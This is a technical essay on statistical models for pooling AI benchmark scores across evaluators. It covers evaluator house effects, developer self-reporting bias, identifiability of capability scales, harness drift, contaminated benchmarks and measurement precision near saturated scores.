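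*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, applies the same idea on a small scale. Its regression has a term for each judge, a term for each AI model that answered, and a term that applies when the two belong to the same family. The results were consistent with judges favouring their own family, but the correction didn't substantially change how the AI models compared. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human ratings to separate a judge that overrates its own answers from one whose answers really are better. For developers' benchmark scores, independent tests would have to take the place of human ratings.

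### Priors for small evaluators

Two published scores are little evidence of an evaluator's bias, so the hierarchical approach from the Italian polling study pulls poorly measured house effects towards zero. Suppose house effects are typically 3 capability points and a single score is typically off by 4, which is about 10 percentage points in the middle of a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. If an evaluator's scores are 5 capability points too high on average, its estimated house effect would be 1.8 after one score and 4.6 after 20. The own-model terms can have a similar distribution, but centred on an average estimated in the same fit instead of on zero, because developers probably tend to favour their own AI models.

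This protects against reading too much into a few odd scores, but it doesn't protect against broken data. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) found a public results file that marked every task as failed for a run of Gemini 3 Pro, although the run's description gave a score of 69.6%. That file and one other faulty file, out of 168, would have raised one of the estimated variances more than fivefold. Comparing files with the scores reported elsewhere caught both. A distribution that allows occasional extreme errors would also limit the damage from undetected faults.

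### The nearest published relatives

Bulut's statistical model is the closest to the combined equation. It covers coding agents, each of which consists of an AI model and a scaffold, the program that gives the AI model its tools, prompts and retries. The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of completing a task are

$$\text{AI model effect} + \text{scaffold effect} + \text{pair effect} - \text{task difficulty}$$

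The pair effect covers whatever the separate effects of the AI model and scaffold don't explain, such as the effect of tuning a scaffold to one developer's AI models. It also includes differences between runs with the same labels. Across 143 runs and 62,682 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the AI model accounted for 88% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 8% and the pair for 4%.

A scaffold effect covers only part of what a house effect would. Terminal-Bench runs every submission through one evaluation harness, so the estimates don't measure differences in grading between evaluators. The scaffold term also improved predictions only a little. When Bulut left out a run whose AI model and scaffold both appeared elsewhere, the statistical model's prediction was off by 4.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for a simple average of the same AI model's other runs. On SWE-bench Verified,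 the simple average was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 7.2 points against 7.4. Neither analysis has a term for the release date or the developer.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) had earlier used the same sum, without the pair effect, to join four coding leaderboards. The same combination of AI model and scaffold rarely appears on two leaderboards, but individual AI models and scaffolds recur much more often, which is enough to connect the results. Recurring evaluators and benchmarks could connect results in the same way.

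An older relative comes from exams that people mark. The many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each rater a severity. In a notation close to the one above, the log-odds that rater $j$ gives mark $k$ instead of the mark just below it are

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - D_i - r_j - c_k$$

where $\theta_n$ is the quality of the work, $D_i$ is the difficulty of the question, $r_j$ is the rater's severity and $c_k$ is the extra difficulty of reaching mark $k$. A rater who is one unit stricter has odds 2.7 times lower of giving the higher mark. Severity is a house effect with the sign reversed. The main difference is that every slope is 1, so a strict rater matters equally on every question.

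*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied this to nine AI models that rated social media comments for hate speech. Human annotators had already rated the comments, so the study fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings, then estimated each AI rater's severity on that scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the method to people who label AI systems' output. In both cases several raters judge the same material, which is much less common among evaluators of AI models.

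*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent for the developer offset. It analysed more than 4,000 AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open AI models, using random effects for groups such as the contributor who submitted each one. Contributors accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the AI models' architecture did. Hardy and colleagues warn against attributing this variation to the contributors themselves, since it also reflects differences in training and documentation. Their regression uses an AI model's size, whereas the combined equation uses its release date.

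Hardy and colleagues also point out that many submissions are modified copies of a few base AI models. Treating their deviations $u_m$ as independent would make the trend look more certain than it is. A term shared by all AI models built on the same base would correct this.

Changes within a benchmark need another method. Artificial Analysis rescales its overall index whenever it revises the benchmarks in it, so old and new values aren't comparable. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) instead fits an item response model to the individual scores and treats each revised benchmark as a new item with its own difficulty. If a revision makes a test harder, its estimated difficulty rises and the AI models' estimated capabilities don't change. The old and new versions are then linked through AI models that took both, or through other benchmarks.

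The same method could replace house effects altogether by giving every evaluator's version of every benchmark its own difficulty, as in Lin and Lin's test. But with ten evaluators and 50 benchmarks, the model could then need up to 500 difficulties, whereas the combined equation has 50 difficulties and ten house effects. A compromise is to keep the house effects and add a small term for each combination of evaluator and benchmark, with a prior that keeps the term near zero unless there is clear evidence in the scores that it should be larger.

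### Whether evaluators measure the same thing

Jackman says that pooling polls is valid only if they all measure the same quantity. Election pollsters all try to measure a party's share of the vote, but evaluators who run the same benchmark may not agree on what they want to know. ARC Prize, for example, accepts both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. If ARC-AGI-3 has a slope like the original ARC-AGI's, a house effect would have to be about 30 capability points to explain the gap, one and a half times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Calling that a bias would be misleading, because the two tests measure different things.

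The problem is greatest for agents. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) notes that each agent benchmark has its own permitted actions, software assumptions and scoring, and that the interface, scaffold and spending limit change the results.

The best way to handle this is to decide what the curve should measure before fitting it. An analyst could define capability as what an AI model achieves with minimal standard tools, or with the best harness available, and treat results of the other kind as coming from a separate test-taker. The house effects would then cover only the smaller differences between evaluators who are trying to measure the same thing.

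There is also evidence that evaluations run under different conditions measure something in common. Bulut estimated the ability of 25 AI models on Terminal-Bench without using any runs in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. The estimates correlated at 0.95 with the same AI models' abilities in Terminus 2. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) projects that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks, instead of one, would raise the reliability of the ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Pooling the benchmarks would help much less if they measured unrelated abilities.

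### Whether evaluators overlap

Evaluators of AI overlap far less than Jackman's pollsters did. Reuel and colleagues found scores from more than one party for under 2% of pairings of an AI model with a benchmark. Overlap is somewhat more common in the more selective collection used in Zhu (2026). That paper, *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted an item response model to 4,605 scores to measure how fast the price of AI has fallen. Of its 3,796 pairings, 357 (9%) had more than one published score, though some of those may come from one evaluator using different settings.

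Developers supplied 26% of Zhu's scores overall, but 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that link older AI models to newer ones. Zhu's equation has no evaluator term, so any bias in the developers' scores affects its comparison of older and newer models.

Thin overlap can produce convincing but wrong results. On all 166 usable runs of SWE-bench Verified, Bulut's fit attributed 38% of the variation in ability to scaffolds. But 93 of the 111 AI models appeared in only one scaffold, so the prior largely determined that share. Bulut then repeatedly removed runs whose AI model appeared in only one scaffold, or whose scaffold appeared with only one AI model, until no such runs were left. Only 35 runs remained, and among them the scaffolds' share was 14%, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%.

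Evaluators can be compared even if they never test the same model on the same benchmark. Suppose an independent evaluator finds that AI model Y scores 50% on two benchmarks, both with slopes of 0.1, and that AI model X scores 62% on the second. X is then 5 points more capable than Y and should also score 62% on the first. If a different evaluator reports 69% for X on the first benchmark, its house effect is 3 capability points higher than the independent evaluator's. The share of repeated model-benchmark pairings therefore understates how much information the scores contain about house effects.

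One such comparison is weak evidence, because X may just be good at that benchmark. If a comparison typically misses by 4 points, averaging 16 independent ones would reduce the error to 1 point. Evaluators could create the missing overlap with little extra work by all testing the same few reference AI models. Terminal-Bench ran many AI models in one reference scaffold, and 98 of its 143 runs passed Bulut's filter.

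### Whether the bias is steady

Jackman argues that pollsters tend to settle on a set of procedures for commercial reasons, so a bias in one of their polls is often present in the others. AI evaluators, however, have to revise their harnesses as models gain tools, longer memories and new ways to reason. A scaffold can also change while its label stays the same. When Bulut predicted repeat submissions of the same AI model and scaffold to SWE-bench Verified, the 95% intervals contained the actual ability only 58% of the time. Run-to-run noise contributed to this, and unrecorded changes in scaffold versions and settings probably did too.

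Bias can also vary from case to case on the same day, which a single constant for each judge can't capture. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the marks, from 1 to 5, that 17 AI judges gave news summaries. After they allowed for each judge's severity, the typical error was still 0.83 marks. The AI judges' largest remaining errors were concentrated in marks for consistency with the source, but human raters' were not.

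An analyst can respond to a known change by starting a new series for the evaluator or by treating the revised benchmark as a new item. Unannounced changes are harder to handle, but the analyst can let the house effect drift as a slow random walk. Both approaches need enough overlap before and after the change. Case-by-case variation matters less if the benchmark has many questions and the errors partly cancel. In Bulut's simulations, errors for combinations nobody had run were about 5 percentage points when pair effects had a typical size of 0.3 on the log-odds scale, and 14 or 15 points when the typical size was 1.0. The real pair effects were between 0.3 and 0.6, so assuming a constant effect for each scaffold was a tolerable approximation there.

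None of these remedies can detect a harness improvement that all evaluators adopt at once, because the fit counts it as progress in capability. If all evaluators changed AI judges, that could also distort the trend. Across 33 AI models, Sachdeva and Boudol found a correlation of 0.52 between how severely a model rates and its score on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index. If judges that grade benchmarks behave similarly, replacing old ones with stronger ones could gradually lower all models' scores.

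### Doing without an election

Elections reveal the polls' errors and, as Jackman notes, put pressure on pollsters to correct their methods, but AI has no equivalent. An analyst can fix one trusted evaluator's house effect at zero, or assume that house effects average zero, but either choice defines capability by what that evaluator, or the group on average, measures.

This is less damaging for a trend than for an election forecast, where the difference between 49% and 51% changes the result. The zero of a capability scale is arbitrary, so an error that raises every AI model's score by 3 points doesn't change the estimated rate of progress. The analyst needs the shared error to be constant, which is a weaker requirement than knowing its size.

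Outside measures of capability offer a partial check. Zhu compared estimates for 69 AI models with LMArena, which ranks them by people's preferences between answers, and found a correlation of 0.70 in the expected direction. But Zhu thinks almost any competent measure would pass this test. A ranking also isn't enough to check a capability trend, which depends on the distances between AI models as well as their order. Six of the ten linking benchmarks behaved differently for AI models released in different years, which may mean that test material had leaked into training data. Removing the six hardly changed the order of the AI models (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. Under one method, this reduced the estimated annual fall in the price of AI of a given capability from 59% to 32%.

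Rerunning old AI models is a more direct check on drift. If an AI model gains 3 capability points when an evaluator repeats its 2025 tests with a 2026 harness, those points come from the harness, provided the AI model hasn't changed and its hosting was sound both times. Evaluators have limited time to do this for AI models that only their developers can run. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop serving a version after about sixteen months. Evaluators can keep rerunning AI models with public weights, but these usually trail the frontier, so the reruns could miss a harness improvement that helps only the strongest AI models.

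## Identifiability: what the scores cannot determine

More scores of the same kind reduce chance error, but they can't show which of two sets of capabilities, difficulties and house effects is right if both sets predict exactly the same scores. Statisticians call the parameters unidentifiable in that case.

In the combined equation, a score depends on the slope multiplied by

$$C_m + h_e - D_b$$

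Any change to the parameters that leaves this product the same for every test cannot be detected from the data. The examples below use a slope of 0.1 unless stated otherwise. At that slope, a sum of 5 gives an expected score of 62%.

### The zero and the unit

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sigma(0.1\,[150 + 0 - 145]) &= 62\% \\
\sigma(0.1\,[160 + 0 - 155]) &= 62\%
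\end{aligned}$$

Neither does doubling every capability, house effect and difficulty while halving every slope:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sigma(0.1\,[150 + 0 - 145]) &= 62\% \\
\sigma(0.05\,[300 + 0 - 290]) &= 62\%
\end{aligned}$$

Ho and colleagues note that the multiplier could be negative. That would reverse the scale, putting the best AI models at the bottom and giving every benchmark a negative slope. Requiring positive slopes rules this out.

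Fixing two numbers removes the rest of the ambiguity. Ho and colleagues anchored the scale with one benchmark's difficulty and slope, and Epoch AI anchors it with the capability values of two AI models. Either choice preserves the order of the AI models and the ratio of any two gaps between them. But the size of a point depends on the anchors, so a rate of "ten points a year" can't be interpreted without knowing them. The estimates barely changed when Ho and colleagues tried other benchmarks as anchors. The small differences probably came from their penalty on large values, which depends on where zero is.

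House effects add another free shift, since raising all of them and all the difficulties by 3 also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix a third number, such as one trusted evaluator's house effect.

### When only one evaluator runs the tests

Some evaluators run only benchmarks that nobody else runs. Their scores reveal $D_b - h_e$, but not the two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
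\sigma(0.1\,[150 + 0 - 145]) &= 62\% \\
\sigma(0.1\,[150 + 3 - 148]) &= 62\%
\end{aligned}$$

The scores cannot determine whether the benchmark is harder and the evaluator more lenient, or the reverse. This doesn't affect a capability curve, because the AI model's capability is 150 either way. It does affect comparisons between benchmarks, because the estimated difficulty includes the effect of that evaluator's harness. A second evaluator could resolve the ambiguity by running the same benchmark, or the first could do so by running a benchmark that others also use.

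A developer that is alone in testing its AI models creates a more serious problem, because its scores reveal only $C_m + h_e$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sigma(0.1\,[153 + 0 - 145]) &= 69\% \\
\sigma(0.1\,[150 + 3 - 145]) &= 69\%
\end{aligned}$$

The capability is now uncertain. The developer could test rivals whose capability is already known, but only an outside test of its own AI models would reveal any extra advantage it gives them. If an independent evaluator with a house effect of zero gets 62% on the same benchmark, the capability is 150 and the developer's own tests read 3 points high. If that bias is steady, the same correction applies to all the developer's other AI models. Any error in the correction would affect them all too, which is a reason to base it on several outside tests.

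A steady bias doesn't distort a developer's own rate of progress, because it raises the scores of all its AI models equally. But it can distort the frontier's apparent progress when a different developer takes the lead. If a developer with unbiased scores leads in 2025 and one whose scores are 3 points too high leads in 2026, the frontier appears to gain 3 points more than it actually does. The change of pollster at Newspoll had the same effect on Labor's apparent support.

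### Groups with no link

Imagine that the AI models of 2022 had scores only on old benchmarks, and those of 2026 only on new ones. An analyst could add 20 to every capability and difficulty in the newer group without changing a single prediction:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sigma(0.1\,[150 + 0 - 145]) &= 62\% \\
\sigma(0.1\,[170 + 0 - 165]) &= 62\%
\end{aligned}$$

The older group stays where it was, so this shift adds 20 points of progress over four years. The newer group could also have a different unit, because its capabilities and slopes can be rescaled separately from the older group's.

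One AI model that took tests from both groups would fix the shift but not the unit. Adding a second model with a different capability would fix both. A single benchmark that AI models from both groups took can also fix both, because it has a difficulty and a slope, provided it works the same way for both groups.

The link is weak if the shared scores are close to 0% or 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the difference between 97% and 98% corresponds to about 4 capability points, so a small grading error could shift the capability estimates for a whole generation of AI models. Ho and colleagues had scores for only a handful of AI models released before 2023, and left those models out of their main analysis. Including them lowered the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower before 2023, but the links to those models are also less reliable.

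### A drift that all evaluators share

Suppose evaluators test each AI model only when it is released, and all evaluators' harnesses improve at the same rate. The table compares two explanations of the same scores on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145. Each cell gives the capability plus the house effect, then the expected score.

| Test | Capability rises 5 points a year, harnesses stay the same | Capability rises 2 points a year, harnesses add 3 |
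|---|---|---|
| 2024 AI model, tested in 2024 | 140 + 0: 38% | 140 + 0: 38% |
| 2025 AI model, tested in 2025 | 145 + 0: 50% | 142 + 3: 50% |
| 2024 AI model, tested again in 2025 | 140 + 0: 38% | 140 + 3: 45% |

The first two rows can't distinguish the explanations, although one has AI improving two and a half times as fast as the other. In general, let $t_m$ be an AI model's release date and $t$ the date of the test. Adding $c\,t_m$ to each capability and subtracting $c\,t$ from each house effect changes the sum by

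$$c\,(t_m - t)$$

which is zero if every test takes place at release. The value of $c$ could then be anything, and so could the rate of progress.

The third row breaks the tie. When an evaluator repeats an old test with today's harness, the AI model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty are the same both times, so they cancel:

$$\frac{\text{log-odds now} - \text{log-odds then}}{\alpha_b} = h_{\text{now}} - h_{\text{then}}$$

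A rise from 38% to 45% is a change of 0.3 in log-odds, or 3 capability points. Testing a new AI model with a preserved copy of the old harness would give the same information. Running a new benchmark on old and new AI models in the same month would too, because the same house effect would apply to all of them.

Zhu's data already contain some of this evidence. Of the 230 AI models with mock AIME scores, 48 were released before the benchmark, so they were probably tested some time after release. An analyst needs the date of each test to use such scores. Older benchmarks are less helpful. For example, none of the 215 MMLU scores Zhu examined came from a model released before MMLU.

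Re-testing also works only if a harness helps old and new AI models equally. If ARC-AGI-3 has a slope like the original ARC-AGI's, the harnesses that kept more of an AI model's reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's capability estimate by about 7 points and the newer GPT-6 Astra's by about 30. The larger figure is imprecise because Astra's score was close to 100%, but even a score of 95% would have meant a gain of 12 points. Re-testing only the older AI model would therefore have underestimated how much the harness helped the newer one. Running both AI models with both harnesses would reveal the difference, but the analyst would still have to decide whether the ability to use a better harness counts as capability.

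### What a prior can hide

A Bayesian fit produces an estimate for every parameter, even one the scores can't determine. For the developer whose scores determine only that $C_m + h_e$ is 153, suppose the trend predicts a capability of 145, with a typical deviation of 4. Suppose also that house effects centre on zero, with a typical size of 3. The sum is 8 points above the trend's prediction, and the fit divides those points in proportion to the variances, 16 and 9. This gives a capability estimate of 150.1 and a house effect estimate of 2.9, each with a standard error of 2.4.

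The data determined only the sum of the two estimates. The split between them, and so the apparent bias, came from the analyst's assumption about the typical size of house effects. If the analyst had assumed that house effects are typically 1 point, the estimates would have been 152.5 and 0.5, and the standard error would have fallen to 1.0. The predicted scores would be identical. Further tests by the same developer would not change either set of estimates.

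Refitting with a different prior exposes the problem. So does adding simulated scores of the kind already available and checking whether the interval's width shrinks towards zero. Leaving a term out of the equation is also a very strong prior. Because the ECI has no term for drift in harnesses, its fit assumes that the drift is exactly zero.

The penalty that Ho and colleagues used could hide a missing link between groups. It pulls capabilities and difficulties towards zero, so two unlinked groups, such as the AI models of 2022 and those of 2026, would both be centred near zero and appear about equally capable. Epoch AI's current fit uses flat priors, so it should instead give an unlinked group a very wide interval. Even when the groups are linked, its estimates of capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated, which suggests that the scores determine some combinations of them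 better than the separate values. The default sampling method needs about 12,000 draws per chain because of these correlations.

The scores can also fail to determine a benchmark's noise level. When Zhu tried to give each benchmark its own noise level without a prior, no best fit existed. If a benchmark has only a few scores, a curve can pass exactly through all of them, and the fit then keeps improving as the assumed noise shrinks towards zero. Zhu instead used one noise level for all 64 benchmarks. Epoch AI keeps separate levels and uses a prior to stop them from shrinking to zero, so the estimated noise of a benchmark with five scores comes mostly from the other benchmarks.

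### Benchmarks that change for newer AI models

Re-testing old AI models can't detect leaked questions, because a leak makes a benchmark easier only for AI models trained after it.

Zhu tested for this kind of change in the ten benchmarks that link older AI models to newer ones in *The Price of Intelligence*. To qualify as a link, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from models released before 1 July 2024 and at least ten from models released after it. The later models' scores also had to have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points, so that the benchmark still separated them. Zhu fitted these ten benchmarks first, with GPQA Diamond's difficulty fixed at 0 and its slope at 1, then kept their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. This stops new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but any fault in the ten affects every model's estimate.

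The test adds a term to the equation for each linking benchmark. In the notation used here, it is

$$\text{log-odds of the score} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b - \gamma_b z_m) + \text{error}$$

where $z_m$ is 1 for later AI models and 0 for earlier ones. If $\gamma_b$ is −3, the benchmark is 3 points easier for later AI models than for earlier ones of the same capability. Zhu first let each benchmark's curve bend, because a nearly solved benchmark could otherwise seem to change only because later AI models are stronger.

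The version Zhu planned as the main test compares AI models released before and after the benchmark's publication, since questions are much more likely to leak once they are public. Seven of the ten benchmarks had too few earlier AI models for this comparison. The test flagged the other three: the mock AIME, WeirdML and a set of tasks from the evaluator METR. A second version divides AI models by calendar year of release. It could test nine benchmarks and flagged six: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI.

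The mock AIME and WeirdML were flagged in the first version but not in the second. MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, is the only linking benchmark with no flag, but it couldn't be tested in the main version. Zhu's comparison without the six flagged benchmarks therefore measures how much the results depend on them, but it doesn't give a clean scale.

The flags are consistent with leaks, but they could have other causes. For five of the six benchmarks that the second version flagged, the scores come mainly from developers. If developers' harnesses improved over the years, those benchmarks would also have become easier for later AI models. This can't explain the flag on GPQA Diamond, which Epoch AI ran itself, but a change in Epoch AI's own harness might.

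The test can detect only differences between benchmarks. If every benchmark became easier for later AI models by the same amount, $\gamma$ would be the same for all of them, and

$$C_m - D_b - \gamma z_m = (C_m - \gamma z_m) - D_b$$

The fit would count the whole change as capability, with no sign of a problem. When some benchmarks move by 3 points relative to the others, either group could be the one that changed. Evaluators could find out which by writing new questions to the same specification and giving both the original and new sets to old and new AI models. If the original questions had leaked, scores would drop more from the original set to the new one for newer AI models than for older models.

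Ho and colleagues made a related comparison between benchmarks whose scores major developers report and those whose scores they don't. They fitted each group separately, which gave each its own zero and unit, so they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor and repeated the comparison with different anchors. AI models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report, about a fifth of a year's progress. But random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so the comparison doesn't establish or rule out an advantage of that size.

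### Why the spacing matters

Leaving out the six flagged benchmarks nearly halved Zhu's estimate of how fast AI prices fell but hardly changed the ranking. This is because the price index subtracts the value of the gain in capability from the change in the average list price, and it calculates that value from an estimate of how much more buyers pay for a more capable AI model.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average list price rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms. With all ten linking benchmarks and no correction for errors in the capability estimates, the gain in capability was worth 0.96 a year. The price at constant capability therefore changed by

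$$0.07 - 0.96 = -0.89$$

a year, which is a fall of 59%. Without the six flagged benchmarks, the gain was worth only 0.46 and the fall was 32%.

The average capability of the AI models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in both cases, but the change in spacing halved the estimated price of one standard deviation of capability. The choice of zero and unit can't explain this, because any fixed choice cancels out of the index.

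Zhu also tried two corrections for errors in the capability estimates. One gave annual falls of 53% with the six benchmarks and 30% without them. The other gave 40% and 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Even with perfect links, the scores don't show whether the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the step from 140 to 150. An analyst can replace capability with any smooth increasing function of it, $g(C)$, and change the benchmark curves to match:

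$$\text{expected score} = F_b(C) = F_b\big(g^{-1}(g(C))\big)$$

The new capabilities and new curves together predict exactly the same scores. In the table below, capability rises by one unit a year on the usual logistic scale. The last column gives scores on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1.

| Year | Logistic scale, $C$ | $e^C$ | $1 - e^{-C}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 27% |
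| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.63 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.86 | 73% |
| 4 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.95 | 88% |

Progress is steady on the logistic scale, accelerates on the next and levels off on the last. The matching curves needn't be strange either. If $S = e^C$ and $B = e^D$, the logistic curve becomes

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{S}{S + B}$$

The logistic scale comes from requiring every benchmark to have the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. Only the scale's zero and unit are then arbitrary.

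METR's time horizon is a real example of a different scale. It is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take skilled people, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues found that its logarithm rises roughly linearly with their capability estimates. Their central trend of 0.55 capability units a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold each year, which means that much the same progress is linear on their scale and exponential on METR's.

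### The case against reading the slope

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that capability scales can put AI models roughly in order but can't measure the distances between them. A logistic scale assumes that going from 27% to 50% takes the same increase in capability as going from 50% to 73%, whether the tasks are chess puzzles, science questions or coding. Lewis sees little reason to expect that. Unless we assume that the curve relating score to capability has the same shape for every kind of task, the scores determine only the models' order.

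In principle, data near the ends of the curve could show which shape is right. Chess ratings, for example, switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. But Lewis notes that AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy for this. The near-tie between the logistic curve and the straight line in the 2025 fit supports this view.

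Lewis also thinks the scale depends on how people design benchmarks. Designers want tests that separate current AI models, so new benchmarks may become more sensitive to small differences. The same scores could then reflect either more sensitive tests or larger gaps in capability. Similarly, if favourites win more often in tennis than in football, we can't tell from match results alone whether tennis matches are better at revealing the stronger side or the gaps between top tennis players are wider.

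Lewis would not be satisfied even if every benchmark had the same slope. Equal steps on the capability scale would then mean equal changes in the log-odds of answering questions correctly, but being good at answering mathematics questions isn't the same as being good at mathematics. Similarly, faster footballers are usually better, but running 10% faster doesn't make a player 10% better.

Ho and colleagues' scale puts GPT-4 about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1.0 above GPT-4, although many people found the second step less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller, or that the sparse early data are unreliable. Lewis argues that the distances are products of the statistical model, so there is no reason for them to match anyone's impressions.

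*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) makes a similar argument about individual benchmarks. The designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If an AI model's score on a 300-problem mathematics benchmark jumps by 20 points, the model may have improved at mathematics broadly, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. Lizka accepts benchmarks for rough rankings and for tracking milestones, but not for judging whether progress has sped up or for extending trend lines. Lizka also doubts that combining benchmarks would cancel out the distortions, because benchmarks have similar designs and twenty of them may contain only about three independent pieces of evidence.

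Lizka and Lewis disagree about time horizons. Lizka is more comfortable with them because hours are a natural unit. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

### What survives a change of scale

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear. It says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

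Under the logistic equation, a 10-point gain always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, which is 2.7 for a slope of 0.1. Equal gains therefore have a definite meaning, as long as the common curve fits. Calling them equally impressive is a separate judgement, which the scores can't support.

Lewis accepts that replacing the logistic curve with another reasonable one would probably not change the broad picture. The objection is therefore weaker against a claim that AI has improved a great deal than against a claim that it improved 30% faster in one year than in another. It is strongest when the scores for the two years fall on different parts of the scale and come from different benchmarks.

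A forecaster can also treat the choice of scale as a hypothesis and test it. In the table above, a straight line through years 2 and 3 on the logistic scale predicts a score of 88% in year 4, while one on the $e^C$ scale predicts 82%. Both scales fit the past scores equally well, but the year-4 score will be evidence for one over the other. A scale on which trends have continued in straight lines is useful for forecasting, even if its units have no deeper meaning.

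Some comparisons don't depend on the scale. If one developer reaches a given level of capability nine months after another, the lag is nine months on any increasing scale. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable AI models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress at the estimated rate. Measuring gaps in months avoids the question of whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability, but it still requires the order of the AI models to be right.

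## Saturation: what a nearly solved benchmark can still tell

AI models are hardest to rank at the frontier, where many scores are close to 100%. A model that scores 97% may be slightly better than one that scores 95%, or much better, or the gap may be due to chance. A score is more informative when the expected score rises quickly with capability and scores vary little for other reasons.

### How much one score reveals

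On the ECI's logistic curve, one more point of capability raises the expected score $\mu$ by $\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)$. With a slope of 0.1, that is 2.5 percentage points at a score of 50% but only about 0.5 at 95%. The noise in a score also shrinks towards the ends of the range, since Epoch AI assumes that its standard deviation is $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Dividing the noise by the gain gives the error in capability points:

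$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}{\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)} = \frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

Statisticians call one divided by the squared standard error the information in a score:

$$\text{information} \approx \frac{\alpha_b^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

This treats the benchmark's difficulty and slope as known, so real errors are larger.

A cruder assumption is that the noise is the same at every score. The standard error is then $\sigma_b/(\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu))$, which grows much faster near the ceiling. The table uses a slope of 0.1 and $\sigma_b = 0.05$.

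| Expected score | Gain in score per capability point | Capability error, ECI's noise | Capability error, constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 4.6 | 10.5 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10.1 | 50.5 |

Information from independent scores adds up. Under the ECI's assumption, about five benchmarks on which an AI model scores 95% provide as much information about its capability as one on which it scores 50%. Under constant noise, it would take about 28.

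The error near the ceiling is also lopsided. If an AI model scores 95%, noise that lowers the score by 2.2 percentage points would lower its estimated capability by 3.9 points, while noise that raises the score by the same amount would raise the estimate by 6.0. A perfect score sets no upper limit on the model's capability and shows only that it is well above the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI counts anything above 99.9% as 99.9% before fitting, because its noise distribution can't produce a score of exactly 100%.

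A steeper benchmark measures capability more precisely until it nears saturation. Suppose ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08, both have a $\sigma_b$ of 0.05. For an AI model with a capability of 145, the error is 1.0 points with ARC-AGI and 2.5 with WeirdML. At 175, it is 10.7 with ARC-AGI and 4.5 with WeirdML. WeirdML becomes more precise at a capability of about 163, where the expected score on ARC-AGI is 98%.

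A benchmark's slope also affects how long it stays useful. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best scores would go from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. These times roughly match Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

### What wrong answer keys do near the ceiling

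An AI model's score varies less by chance near the ceiling, where the model is expected to miss perhaps 5% of the questions, than in the middle of the range, where it is expected to miss half. Published scores do scatter less near the ends of the range than in the middle, which fits the ECI's assumption better than an assumption of constant noise.

Wrong answer keys support the more pessimistic assumption, because the share of the score lost to them does not shrink as AI models improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong and nobody knows, so the best possible score is 95%. With a slope of 0.1, an AI model that scores 93% appears to be 26 capability points above the benchmark's difficulty. Correcting for the ceiling raises the score to 98% and the estimate to 38 points. For an AI model that scores 50%, the same correction raises the estimate by only one capability point.

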